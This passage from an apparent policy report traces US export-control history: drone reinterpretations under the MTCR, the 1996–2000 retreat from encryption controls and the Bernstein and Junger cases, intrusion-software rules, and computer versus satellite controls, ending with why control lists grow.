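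In March 2018 the United States proposed treating drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II, while keeping cruise missiles in Category I. The members discussed the proposal at many meetings, including five of technical experts and two full plenaries, and the United States revised it several times. But the members can change the annex only by consensus. Ford complained that a single country, such as "a bellicose geopolitical revisionist", could hold up even a sensible reform indefinitely. He did not name the country, but Russia, which is a member, seems the most likely.

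On July 24, 2020, the White House announced that it would use its "national discretion" to treat the slower drones as Category II anyway. Ford argued that the guidelines allowed this because the decision to export is the "sole and sovereign judgement" of each government. He also pointed out that evidence can overcome a presumption, such as the presumption of innocence. His comparison is weak in one respect, because the United States had set aside the presumption of denial in advance for a whole class of drones, not case by case as a court would. But no other member had the authority to overrule the United States.

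In COCOM, an item stayed under embargo when members deadlocked. Changing the MTCR's rules requires consensus, but its members license their own exports. A deadlock therefore leaves the rules unchanged, and each government can still interpret them less strictly.

### Further changes in 2025 and 2026

President Biden kept the 2020 policy and loosened controls further. According to the trade publication Breaking Defense (2025), he signed a memorandum on January 3, 2025 that took effect immediately, but the government did not release the full text. The White House summary describes more flexible, case-by-case review for exports of some Category I military missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls. Exports of complete factories remained prohibited.

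The change for space launchers was notable because in 1990 the United States had pressed France not to sell Brazil rocket motors for a launcher, arguing that a big launcher was no different from a big missile. The Wisconsin Project pointed out at the time that the State Department had nevertheless licensed a Chicago firm to heat-treat seven motor casings for Brazil's largest rocket.

On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Manned aircraft are outside the MTCR, so this removed the strong presumption of denial. The wording quoted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) has no limit on drone speed, unlike the 2020 policy. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reports that the change opened the way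 for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

The State Department still judges each sale individually. At the time of the announcement, the United States was not supplying large drones to Ukraine because it feared that enemies would obtain the technology. The Washington Institute (2025), a think tank that welcomed the change, noted that the administration had not yet set out clear principles for deciding which drones to sell and to whom.

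The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was more cautious with civilian drones. Its rule *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (January 2026) let exporters send some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers to close partners without an individual license. The rule excluded any drone that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, and BIS expected it to save only about 30 license applications a year. The August 2026 drone rule kept missile controls on every drone that can fly 300 km, whatever its payload. According to Steptoe, it also extended the January exception to some military drones, but only to models that BIS has approved.

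The controls also narrowed in reach. In July 2026, BIS removed some license requirements on missiles, rocket systems and drones going to the United Arab Emirates, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). The UAE is not a member of the MTCR. The Congressional Research Service cites press and expert reports that the UAE has exported Category I drones, though an Emirati official denied this in 2018.

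### The dispute over the drone changes

Arms control advocates object mainly to the precedent set by the 2020 decision. The regime is voluntary, so if the United States reinterprets a rule it finds inconvenient, other members can do the same. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a think tank, as saying that the decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Senator Bob Menendez warned that the decision would put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both likely buyers, had killed civilians in air strikes in Yemen.

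Ford replied that slow drones pose little threat as carriers of nuclear weapons, and that refusing to sell them does not stop them from spreading and leaves the market to sellers outside the regime, who attach fewer conditions. By this argument, American sales can help nonproliferation, because the United States can monitor how buyers use the drones and forbid them to arm unarmed ones without permission.

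There is good evidence that buyers had alternatives. Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq, all US partners, have bought Chinese drones, according to the Washington Institute. But the regime does not explain all of the competition. Lewis argues in *H200* that American refusals to sell created powerful rivals in Turkey, Israel and China. Turkey is a member of the MTCR, and Israel says it follows the guidelines, so freedom from the rules cannot fully explain those two countries' success. Stohl also said in 2020 that demand was moving toward smaller drones, to which the Category I restraints do not apply. She predicted that the new policy would not win markets that Chinese or Israeli firms already dominated. The Saudi request for Reapers counts against that prediction, at least for the largest drones.

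The military risk of the drones themselves is hard to judge. Experts have worried for at least 25 years that a hostile government could turn a drone into a cruise missile, but the research organization RAND played down this danger in reports in 2014 and 2018. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether any country has tried.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies are also using more and more. The January 2025 memorandum moved partly in that direction by easing the review of certain Category I missiles for trusted partners, but it kept a general policy against helping countries outside the regime acquire such missiles.

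## Why were most encryption controls given up?

The United States gave up most of its encryption controls between 1998 and 2000, mainly because online commerce needed strong encryption and foreign firms could supply it. Two free-speech lawsuits added pressure and probably explain why the government lifted controls on published source code in particular. The encryption entries stayed on the control list, so counting the items on it would miss nearly all of this contraction.

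### A munition with a 40-bit limit

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as tanks and fighter jets. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and owners of home computers wanted encryption too, so the old military control came to cover a growing civilian trade without anyone rewriting it.

An encryption program scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. DES, which the US government adopted as its standard in 1977, uses 56-bit keys.

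In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 40-bit key takes about 12 seconds, every 56-bit key about nine days, and every 64-bit key about six and a half years. Trying every 128-bit key would take billions of times the age of the universe.

From 1992 companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, while stronger products generally needed a license from the State Department. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered one of the 40-bit keys in about eight days, mostly using idle time on ordinary workstations. The limit stayed at 40 bits while computers got faster, so exported products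 became less secure every year.

### The case for the controls

The security agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official who argued that the spread of encryption would help foreign targets hide information vital to national security. He noted that foreign militaries had long used encryption on battlefields and aboard ships, and that terrorists and drug smugglers could use it too.

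On this argument, the controls could be useful without stopping every determined government, because the agencies could read much of the world's ordinary traffic with little effort as long as the most popular products used weak keys. Outsiders could not check how much intelligence the controls protected, because the government kept the evidence secret.

The weak keys also left foreign customers of American companies exposed to criminals. Some of the damage outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

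### Clipper and key recovery

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key. The manufacturer would split a second key, unique to each chip, between two government agencies. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

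Using the chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government bought it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that a user could defeat the escrow. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, but the checksum protecting that block had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a counterfeit block that passed the check by trial and error.

The administration then tried to use export rules to create demand for similar systems. In 1995 it offered to allow exports with 64-bit keys if an approved agent held a spare key. By late 1996 it was promoting a broader version called key recovery, in which officials could obtain the readable text without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compared the plan to Clipper in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) and objected that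 the plan would set up global surveillance without privacy safeguards.

### The transfer to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton directed that all encryption products except those made for military use move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. In a memorandum that day, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the importance of the market to the US economy.

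The dual-use list normally has looser rules, but Clinton kept most of them from applying to encryption in Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). Officials no longer had to consider foreign availability, because the president had determined that exports could do harm even if comparable products were on sale abroad. He added that the facts about those products were too sensitive to disclose or argue in court. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption licenses.

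The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, issued the detailed rules on December 30 in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for release after a seven-day review. A company could export products with 56-bit keys until the end of 1998 if it committed to developing or selling key recovery products. It had to submit a business plan and renew its permission every six months by meeting the plan's milestones.

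The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that each plan would take 40 hours to prepare and each progress report eight. Its *Encryption Items* (1998) summarizes 45 sets of comments, in which some exporters said Commerce was more demanding than the State Department. A company that wanted to add a country to its license only had to write to the State Department, but Commerce required a new application. So the transfer let companies export encryption with longer keys but gave officials more power over what companies developed.

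### The retreat, 1998 to 2000

The government then made exceptions for one industry after another. In September 1998 it allowed banks and other financial institutions in listed countries to receive encryption with keys of any length. On December 31, a second rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), extended this to insurers, health care providers and online merchants. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies in all but seven countries could also receive encryption with keys of any length for internal use. The same rule let companies export most 56-bit products after a technical review and ended the requirement for key recovery plans.

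That month the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also agreed to stop controlling 56-bit encryption and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. Until then, a general exemption for mass-market software had let members leave encryption in such software uncontrolled at any key length. The 1998 agreement took encryption out of that exemption, so members had to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. This loosened the rules for American companies but tightened them for companies in countries that had used the exemption. The members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

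On September 16, 1999, the White House announced a much larger change, which took effect on January 14, 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could export products with any key length to any non-government customer outside the seven countries the United States listed as supporting terrorism. They could also export products that qualified as "retail" to foreign governments. Most new products still needed a technical review, but a company could generally start selling to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a complete request.

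Anyone could now post encryption source code online without a review, even if they charged a licensing fee for products made with it. They only had to email the bureau the web address or a copy of the code. Under the 1996 rules, anyone could publish encryption code in a printed book without a license, but posting the same code online could be an illegal export. In 1997 volunteers in Europe had exploited this difference by scanning printed books containing the source code of PGP, a popular American encryption program.

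### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to criticize the regulations. They controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn data into a short code, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told him that he needed a license to publish the program's source code, and even to publish his academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped its claim that the paper needed a license.

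Federal district judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech. That December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they required official permission before publication, and violated the First Amendment. She reached the same conclusion about the new Commerce rules in August 1997, but put her order on hold while the government appealed.

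On May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision 2–1. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a license on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. Cases referred to the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, regardless of any ideas in it. The majority rejected this argument but stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not find that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on compiled object code. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code in order to use it. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own publications, but not one that could invalidate the regulations as a whole.

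The majority's reasoning covered only source code, but it left Patel's broader order intact because it found that it could not separate the rules on source code from those on other encryption products without rewriting them. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) warned of serious consequences for the government's ability to keep encryption from hostile foreigners. The ruling never took effect. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. After the government changed its rules in January 2000, the court sent the case back to Patel without a rehearing.

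Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in October 2002, a Justice Department lawyer promised that the government would not enforce several of them against researchers. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could return to court if the government made a concrete threat of enforcement (Bernstein 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*).

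The other case concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook freely but would need a license to export an electronic copy containing controlled code. He lost in the district court. On April 4, 2000, the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for his region, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

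The Sixth Circuit did not strike down any rules. It held that national security can outweigh the protection of speech if the government shows that the harms are real and that its regulation would reduce them. It left open whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back to the district court to reconsider under the 2000 rules. Junger settled instead, explaining in an account quoted in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that he did not want to put the appeals court's ruling at risk.

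His case therefore set a binding precedent in that region that source code is protected speech, while Bernstein's left no appellate ruling in force. Neither court decided how far that protection extends to object code, a question that also matters for model weights.

### Which pressures mattered most

McCullagh (2003) reported in *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly* that many people credited the lawsuits with the retreat. A law professor's blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), describes a government strategy of easing the rules whenever courts seemed about to strike them down.

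Government lawyers denied this about the 1996 transfer. In a 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, they pointed out that the president had announced it three weeks before Patel ruled against the old regulations. The timing is weaker evidence than they suggested, because when he announced it Patel had already held that source code was speech. She had also been considering both sides' requests for judgment since September 20, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

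The lawsuits explain the 2000 change to source code rules well, since the new rules freed almost exactly what Bernstein and Junger had wanted to publish. They explain much less about commercial products, which companies mostly sold as object code. The exceptions for banks, insurers and merchants also came before the Ninth Circuit's decision, and they went to the businesses that most needed secure transactions, which suggests that online commerce was the main reason for them.

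Foreign competition probably mattered about as much. Lewis, whom the Commerce Department listed as the contact for its encryption rules from 1996 to 2000, says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended, though he gives no figures. The government's response to Europe is better evidence. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration promised to protect American exporters if the European Union let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. In July the White House announced matching treatment for the EU and eight other countries, and the bureau put it into effect that October in *Revisions to Encryption Items*.

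Companies also helped write the rules. The law firm Steptoe and Johnson (2000) reported that officials had sent selected industry groups a revised draft of the January 2000 regulations, with looser limits on source code and a new definition of "retail". The same companies had objected to the controls in 1996, but lobbying by itself achieved much less then. It achieved more by 1999 because the government had given up on making key recovery a condition of export, and so had little left to bargain for.

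### What survived

Entries 5A002 (encryption hardware) and 5D002 (encryption software) stayed on the list. In 2000 companies still had to submit most products for review, report some sales, and get a license to sell many products to foreign governments. The embargoes on the seven listed countries continued. The security agencies had lost much of their power to block exports, but they could still learn from the reviews and notices what American companies were selling.

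Later rules removed much of the paperwork. In 2002 BIS extended mass-market treatment to products with keys longer than 64 bits. In 2010 it let companies classify many products themselves and report once a year. In 2021 it stopped requiring email notices for most published source code.

Encryption controls shrank greatly in threshold and reach, ending up much looser than the original 40-bit limit. The government's legal powers shrank much less, because Executive Order 13026 remained in force and BIS could still tighten the rules without a new law.

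### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added a control on hacking tools, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's defenses or monitoring to take or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions. The control covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. It did not cover the software itself, so a traveler with an infected phone would not be an exporter.

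Security researchers need much of the same know-how. To get a flaw fixed, they often have to show the manufacturer how an attacker could exploit it, which may amount to explaining how to develop intrusion software.

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a license for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It also planned to refuse most applications for tools that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. Researchers objected that they could need a license to report a bug to a foreign company, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google told BIS that it might need thousands of licenses.

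BIS never put the draft into effect. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to reopen the text, and in December 2017 the members exempted know-how shared to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They kept the controls on software for generating or delivering intrusion software, but narrowed the rest of the software entry from software designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software to only software for commanding and controlling it. The European Union had been applying the original wording since the end of 2014.

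BIS issued its own version in October 2021, with a license exception that covers most sales to most countries. Apart from a few narrow cases, companies still need a license to sell to government users in countries such as China and Russia. The license exception also does not apply if a company knows that a buyer plans to break into systems without the owner's permission. Two weeks later BIS added NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, to the Entity List, which restricted its purchases of ordinary American products as well as hacking tools.

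## Why were computer controls relaxed while satellite controls were tightened?

Presidents Clinton and Bush relaxed the computer controls five times between 1999 and 2002 by changing a number in a regulation. They could not do the same for satellites because in 1998, after a scandal over rocket launches in China, Congress passed a law that put commercial satellites on the munitions list and left the president no power to remove them.

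### Rating a computer

US rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure that depended mostly on processor speed. GAO explained in 1998 that the rating indicated a machine's raw speed but not how fast the machine would run a particular program.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export computers rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2003). By 1994 the threshold had risen to 1,500 MTOPS. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy any computer without a license, and Tier 2 could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without one. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

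Most of the argument was about Tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the highest rating that these countries could buy without a license. The 1999 limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the rest come from GAO and the Commerce Department's account, *High Performance Computers* (2002). From 2000 on, the published rules, such as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), give the same civilian figures. The last column is calculated as explained below.

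| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian limit if it had doubled every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 35,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 46,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 71,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 112,000 |

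### Why a fixed limit tightens

An unchanged limit becomes stricter as computers improve. If performance doubles every d months, a type of machine now rated at P reaches a limit L after d × log2(L/P) months. Suppose a company sold a workstation rated at 1,000 MTOPS in January 1996, when the civilian limit was 7,000, and performance doubled every 18 months. The company's ordinary workstation would reach the limit after 18 × log2(7), or about 50 months. From early 2000, the company would need a license for the faster version of a workstation it had sold freely four years earlier.

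By the same formula, doubling the limit delays the date when computers reach it by only 18 months, however high the limit already is. The July 1999 increase, from 7,000 to 12,300, added less than 15 months, after the limit had not changed for 42 months. The same calculation applies to the limits on total processing performance (TPP) that US rules now set for AI chips.

The last column of the table shows the limit that would have kept pace with an 18-month doubling. The actual civilian limit was below it until January 2001, so the first three raises only partly made up for the growth in computer performance since 1996. The last two raises made the controls looser than they had been in 1996, unless performance was doubling faster than about every 15 months. The machines officials had in mind also suggest a real loosening, since they set the August 2000 limit just above the rating of a computer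 with eight mass-market processors and the 2002 limit with 32-processor machines in mind.

Officials did not raise the Tier 4 limit in the same way. *High Performance Computers* lists the limit as 6 MTOPS in 2001, when most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

### The reasons for the raises

The Commerce Department's stated aim was to keep the limit just above what risky buyers could get from non-US sources. GAO repeatedly found weak evidence that the limit met this aim. In 1998 it reported that American manufacturers knew of no sales they had lost to foreign competitors in Tier 3 countries, and that these countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers. GAO could not assess the 1999 increase because the administration had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms it used to justify the change.

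The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry group. The president's report to Congress predicted that 32-processor servers would be widely available by early 2002 and listed ten companies as makers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one. There was also little trade to protect, since Commerce had received only 16 applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and had approved 15. Defense officials told GAO that the market and the government's ability to control the machines, rather than the machines' military uses, had determined the new level.

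Congress had tried to prevent this kind of decision. In 1997 it learned of sales that had escaped the controls. Russia, for example, had evaded US licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A law passed that November required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Before raising a limit, the president had to report to Congress on whether similar computers were available from other countries, every potential military use of the newly freed computers, and how those uses would affect national security. A higher threshold for the notices took effect only after six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days.

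The reports did not meet these requirements. The August 2000 report mentioned 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit. But the law only required the president to give reasons, and nobody had to accept them. GAO suggested that Congress insist on full compliance before any further change, but Congress did not act on this.

The best argument for raising the limits was that buyers could link many small computers into a cluster. In 2000 GAO itself called the controls ineffective for this reason. Clusters made from ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and a research center in India, a Tier 3 country, had built its own cluster. Two years later the State Department used the same argument to defend the 190,000 limit, and GAO responded by citing a Pentagon analysis that found clusters could not match a single powerful machine.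 Clusters were also hard to run without a manufacturer's software. Although clusters had weakened the controls, a license requirement could still slow a weapons designer's work. In 2001 the agency that runs US nuclear weapons laboratories concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese designers.

The allies played little part in relaxing the computer controls. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 while the Wassenaar list stayed at 28,000, and the European Union complained that nobody had consulted it. Wassenaar's members adopted the American figure in December 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the resulting change to US rules, after which computers up to that level could be exported without a license to any country not under embargo or sanctions.

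MTOPS itself was harder to remove than any of the limits. By 2000 officials and companies agreed that it was outdated, because it ignored factors such as how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. The Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would take a new statute. The government did not switch to weighted teraflops until 2006. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that year's report to Congress incomplete as well.

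### Launch failures in China

From 1988, American law allowed Chinese rockets to launch US-built satellites, and after Tiananmen each launch needed a presidential waiver. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. The same year, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral.

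An insurance broker refused to arrange cover for further launches until someone had explained the failure. The Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and from Hughes, another American satellite maker, but no US officials. The Pentagon later concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the true fault, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). Advice of this kind can also improve ballistic missiles.

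The engineers' advice was already illegal without a license, and it mostly concerned the rocket, which the satellite's export license did not cover. Several members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite controls, as Hoffner (2020) recounts in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*. ITAR is the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for munitions.

*Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, which President Clinton signed on October 17, 1998, moved all satellites and related items on the Commerce list to the munitions list, effective March 15, 1999, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It also required the Pentagon to monitor every foreign launch of an American satellite at the exporter's expense, except launches in NATO countries and other major allies. The Air Force study attributes the change to a report by Christopher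 Cox's House committee, but the committee published its findings in May 1999, seven months after Clinton signed the law.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide a license application and weighed economic interests along with security. The State Department had no deadline and fewer staff, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*. The State Department's controls also applied to any part modified for a satellite, and to foreign satellites that contained such a part.

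### What the satellite controls cost

In *Common Ground*, a column written from the industry's side, Mowry (2000) reported that American companies won 75 percent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. Most geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are large and expensive, so a few orders can swing the share in seven months.

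The Air Force study, which used longer periods, found that the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 52 percent in 1999–2001 and 42 percent in 2002–06. Much of the first fall must have had causes other than the law. Manufacturers record revenue at launch, which The Space Review puts at 20 to 30 months after the contract, so many of the satellites launched in 1999–2001 were ordered before the law took effect.

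The late 1990s are also an unusual baseline, because American companies were then building large groups of low-orbit satellites for telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, both of which went bankrupt in the downturn that followed. For geostationary satellites alone, the American share of launches fell less, from 72 percent in 1994–98 to 62 percent in 2002–06.

Hoffner's strongest evidence against blaming the controls is that the American share of revenue had recovered to 69 percent by 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. He also doubts that the "ITAR-free" satellites the French company Alcatel began marketing in 2002 were important. The State Department later found that the best-selling model contained American parts whose makers had not obtained licenses, and by 2013 the manufacturer had dropped the whole line.

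The recovery shows that the damage was not permanent, but sales might have been higher without the controls. In the Air Force survey, companies attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to the munitions rules, about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales. The companies had an interest in giving a high figure, but their explanation is plausible because they mainly blamed delay, and the State Department was refusing less than 1 percent of applications. Lewis adds that some small American suppliers left the business while the European Union subsidized its own component makers. The controls probably reduced American companies' sales, but the fall in market share overstates the loss.

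### Fifteen years to undo

The Cox committee investigated computer exports as well as satellite exports. It reported that Chinese buyers had evaded the computer controls and were clustering weaker machines to get more power, and it recommended closer checks on how China used American computers. Less than two months after the report came out, President Clinton announced the first of the five increases in the computer limit. He could do this because the limit was set by regulation, whereas Congress had taken that choice away from the president for satellites. Bills to return satellites to Commerce failed in 2000 and 2001, as did a narrower 2004 proposal to let companies send marketing information to close allies without a license.

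If foreign availability had decided the matter, satellite controls would have been relaxed and computer controls tightened, because European companies were selling comparable satellites while GAO had found little foreign competition in powerful computers. But computer makers had a more urgent complaint, since the limit came closer to their ordinary products every year, and their industry was larger. Because commercial pressure on the two controls differed, the difference in law probably explains only part of why they moved in opposite directions.

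In 2009 Congress asked for a study of the risks of moving satellites off the munitions list. The resulting report, the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), found that satellites were the only dual-use items that a law required the government to control as weapons. The president could reclassify anything else. It recommended moving communications satellites without classified components, less capable imaging satellites and most of their parts to the Commerce list.

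By then the Obama administration was reviewing the whole munitions list under its Export Control Reform program, which moved less sensitive items to Commerce Department control. Congress gave the president back his authority over satellite export controls in the defense act for 2013 (Commerce Department, *Export Control Reform*, 2014). The agencies published the new rules on May 13, 2014, according to SatNews (2014), and the transfer of satellites to Commerce took effect that November. Satellites with a purely military or intelligence purpose stayed on the munitions list.

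Congress made it a condition that the embargo on China remain. Commerce put the satellites in new entries, numbered 9x515, and nothing in those entries may go to China, not even a minor American part inside a foreign satellite. Before the 1998 law, presidents had signed waivers that let China launch American satellites. The controls are now roughly back to their 1998 level for most other countries, but stricter for China.

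## What makes control lists grow, and what makes them shrink?

Between 1999 and 2002, the United States kept loosening its controls on computers while its satellite controls stayed at their strictest, even though China was the main concern in both cases. Any theory of why controls grow has to allow for cases like computers.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, makes the fullest case that control lists grow, comparing COCOM with today's controls on China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the recent controls as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict limits on a few technologies. William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in the 1990s, recalls in CSIS's *The Rant Continues* that he used to make the same promise in a speech about higher fences around fewer items, and that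 officials in every administration since have given that speech too.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that control lists grow because civilian and military technology are hard to separate, governments use controls for wider foreign policy goals, and politicians compete to look tough.

### Why the yard grows

An army draws on the whole economy behind it, so a government may first control a weapon part, then the machine that makes it, then the know-how behind the machine. The Pentagon's Bucy Report of 1976 extended this reasoning to ordinary office computers, on the grounds that using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. China now has an official policy of fusing its military and civilian industries, and some members of Congress treat any trade that enriches China as a military risk.

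This reasoning has no obvious stopping point. In 1909 the naval powers drew up three wartime lists: goods a navy could always seize, goods it could sometimes seize and goods it could never seize. According to Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, governments could move goods to a stricter list on their own, and during the First World War they moved nearly everything. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, explains that very few goods are irrelevant to a country's ability to fight.

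But governments can choose to limit how far a list grows. The Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, could list a large share of the 75 million known chemical substances. According to Evans, its lists remain small because members concentrate on substances that somebody has sought or used for weapons.

Governments also use export controls to punish conduct that has little to do with the technology. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president restrict exports for foreign policy reasons, and Presidents Carter and Reagan did so over the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. Exporters called this "light switch" diplomacy. Today's Entity List includes Chinese organizations that the United States added for breaking sanctions on Iran or for helping to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In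 2023, the United States added six aerospace firms after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the country. Governments can lift such controls when a dispute ends, so control lists may shrink as well as grow. The growth lasts only if governments leave the controls in place after the dispute.

Competition between politicians makes control lists grow mainly by influencing the officials who write the rules. During the Biden administration, Republicans said that the Trump administration had imposed more controls, and Senator Marco Rubio called the limits on investment in China "almost laughable". Lind and Mastanduno think such attacks teach officials to err on the side of controlling too much. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale all over the world.

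A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno, "Every day I fought a battle to restrict the size of the yard", and described pressure from the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies to expand it. The official is anonymous and has a motive to blame others, since the administration greatly widened the controls. But the National Academies had found the same pressure in 1991. The defense and intelligence agencies could ask to control any number of items, so they had an incentive to list everything that might conceivably help the Soviet Union.

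All three causes make control lists grow, and Lind and Mastanduno give less attention to what makes them shrink. But their history includes a contraction in the late 1950s and the 1960s, when, they write, the United States generally deferred to allies who wanted to control only a narrow set of technologies.

### How closing one loophole opens the next

Evasion makes controls grow through a chain of steps that can repeat indefinitely:

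1. A government controls a product.
2. Sellers redesign the product so that it falls just outside the rule, or buyers get it through a country that the rule does not cover.
3. Officials extend the rule to the redesigned product or the new route.
4. Buyers look for whatever lies just beyond the extended rule.

The US controls on chips have gone through these steps at least twice. In October 2023, a year after the first broad controls, BIS changed the performance thresholds because companies had designed around them. It also required licenses for exports to 43 more countries, to stop Chinese subsidiaries there from buying chips. Chinese firms then turned to software and chipmaking equipment that were not yet controlled, and in December 2024 BIS added 24 types of equipment and some software. Gregory Allen, an analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that companies look for loopholes every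 day, while the government updates the controls about once a year.

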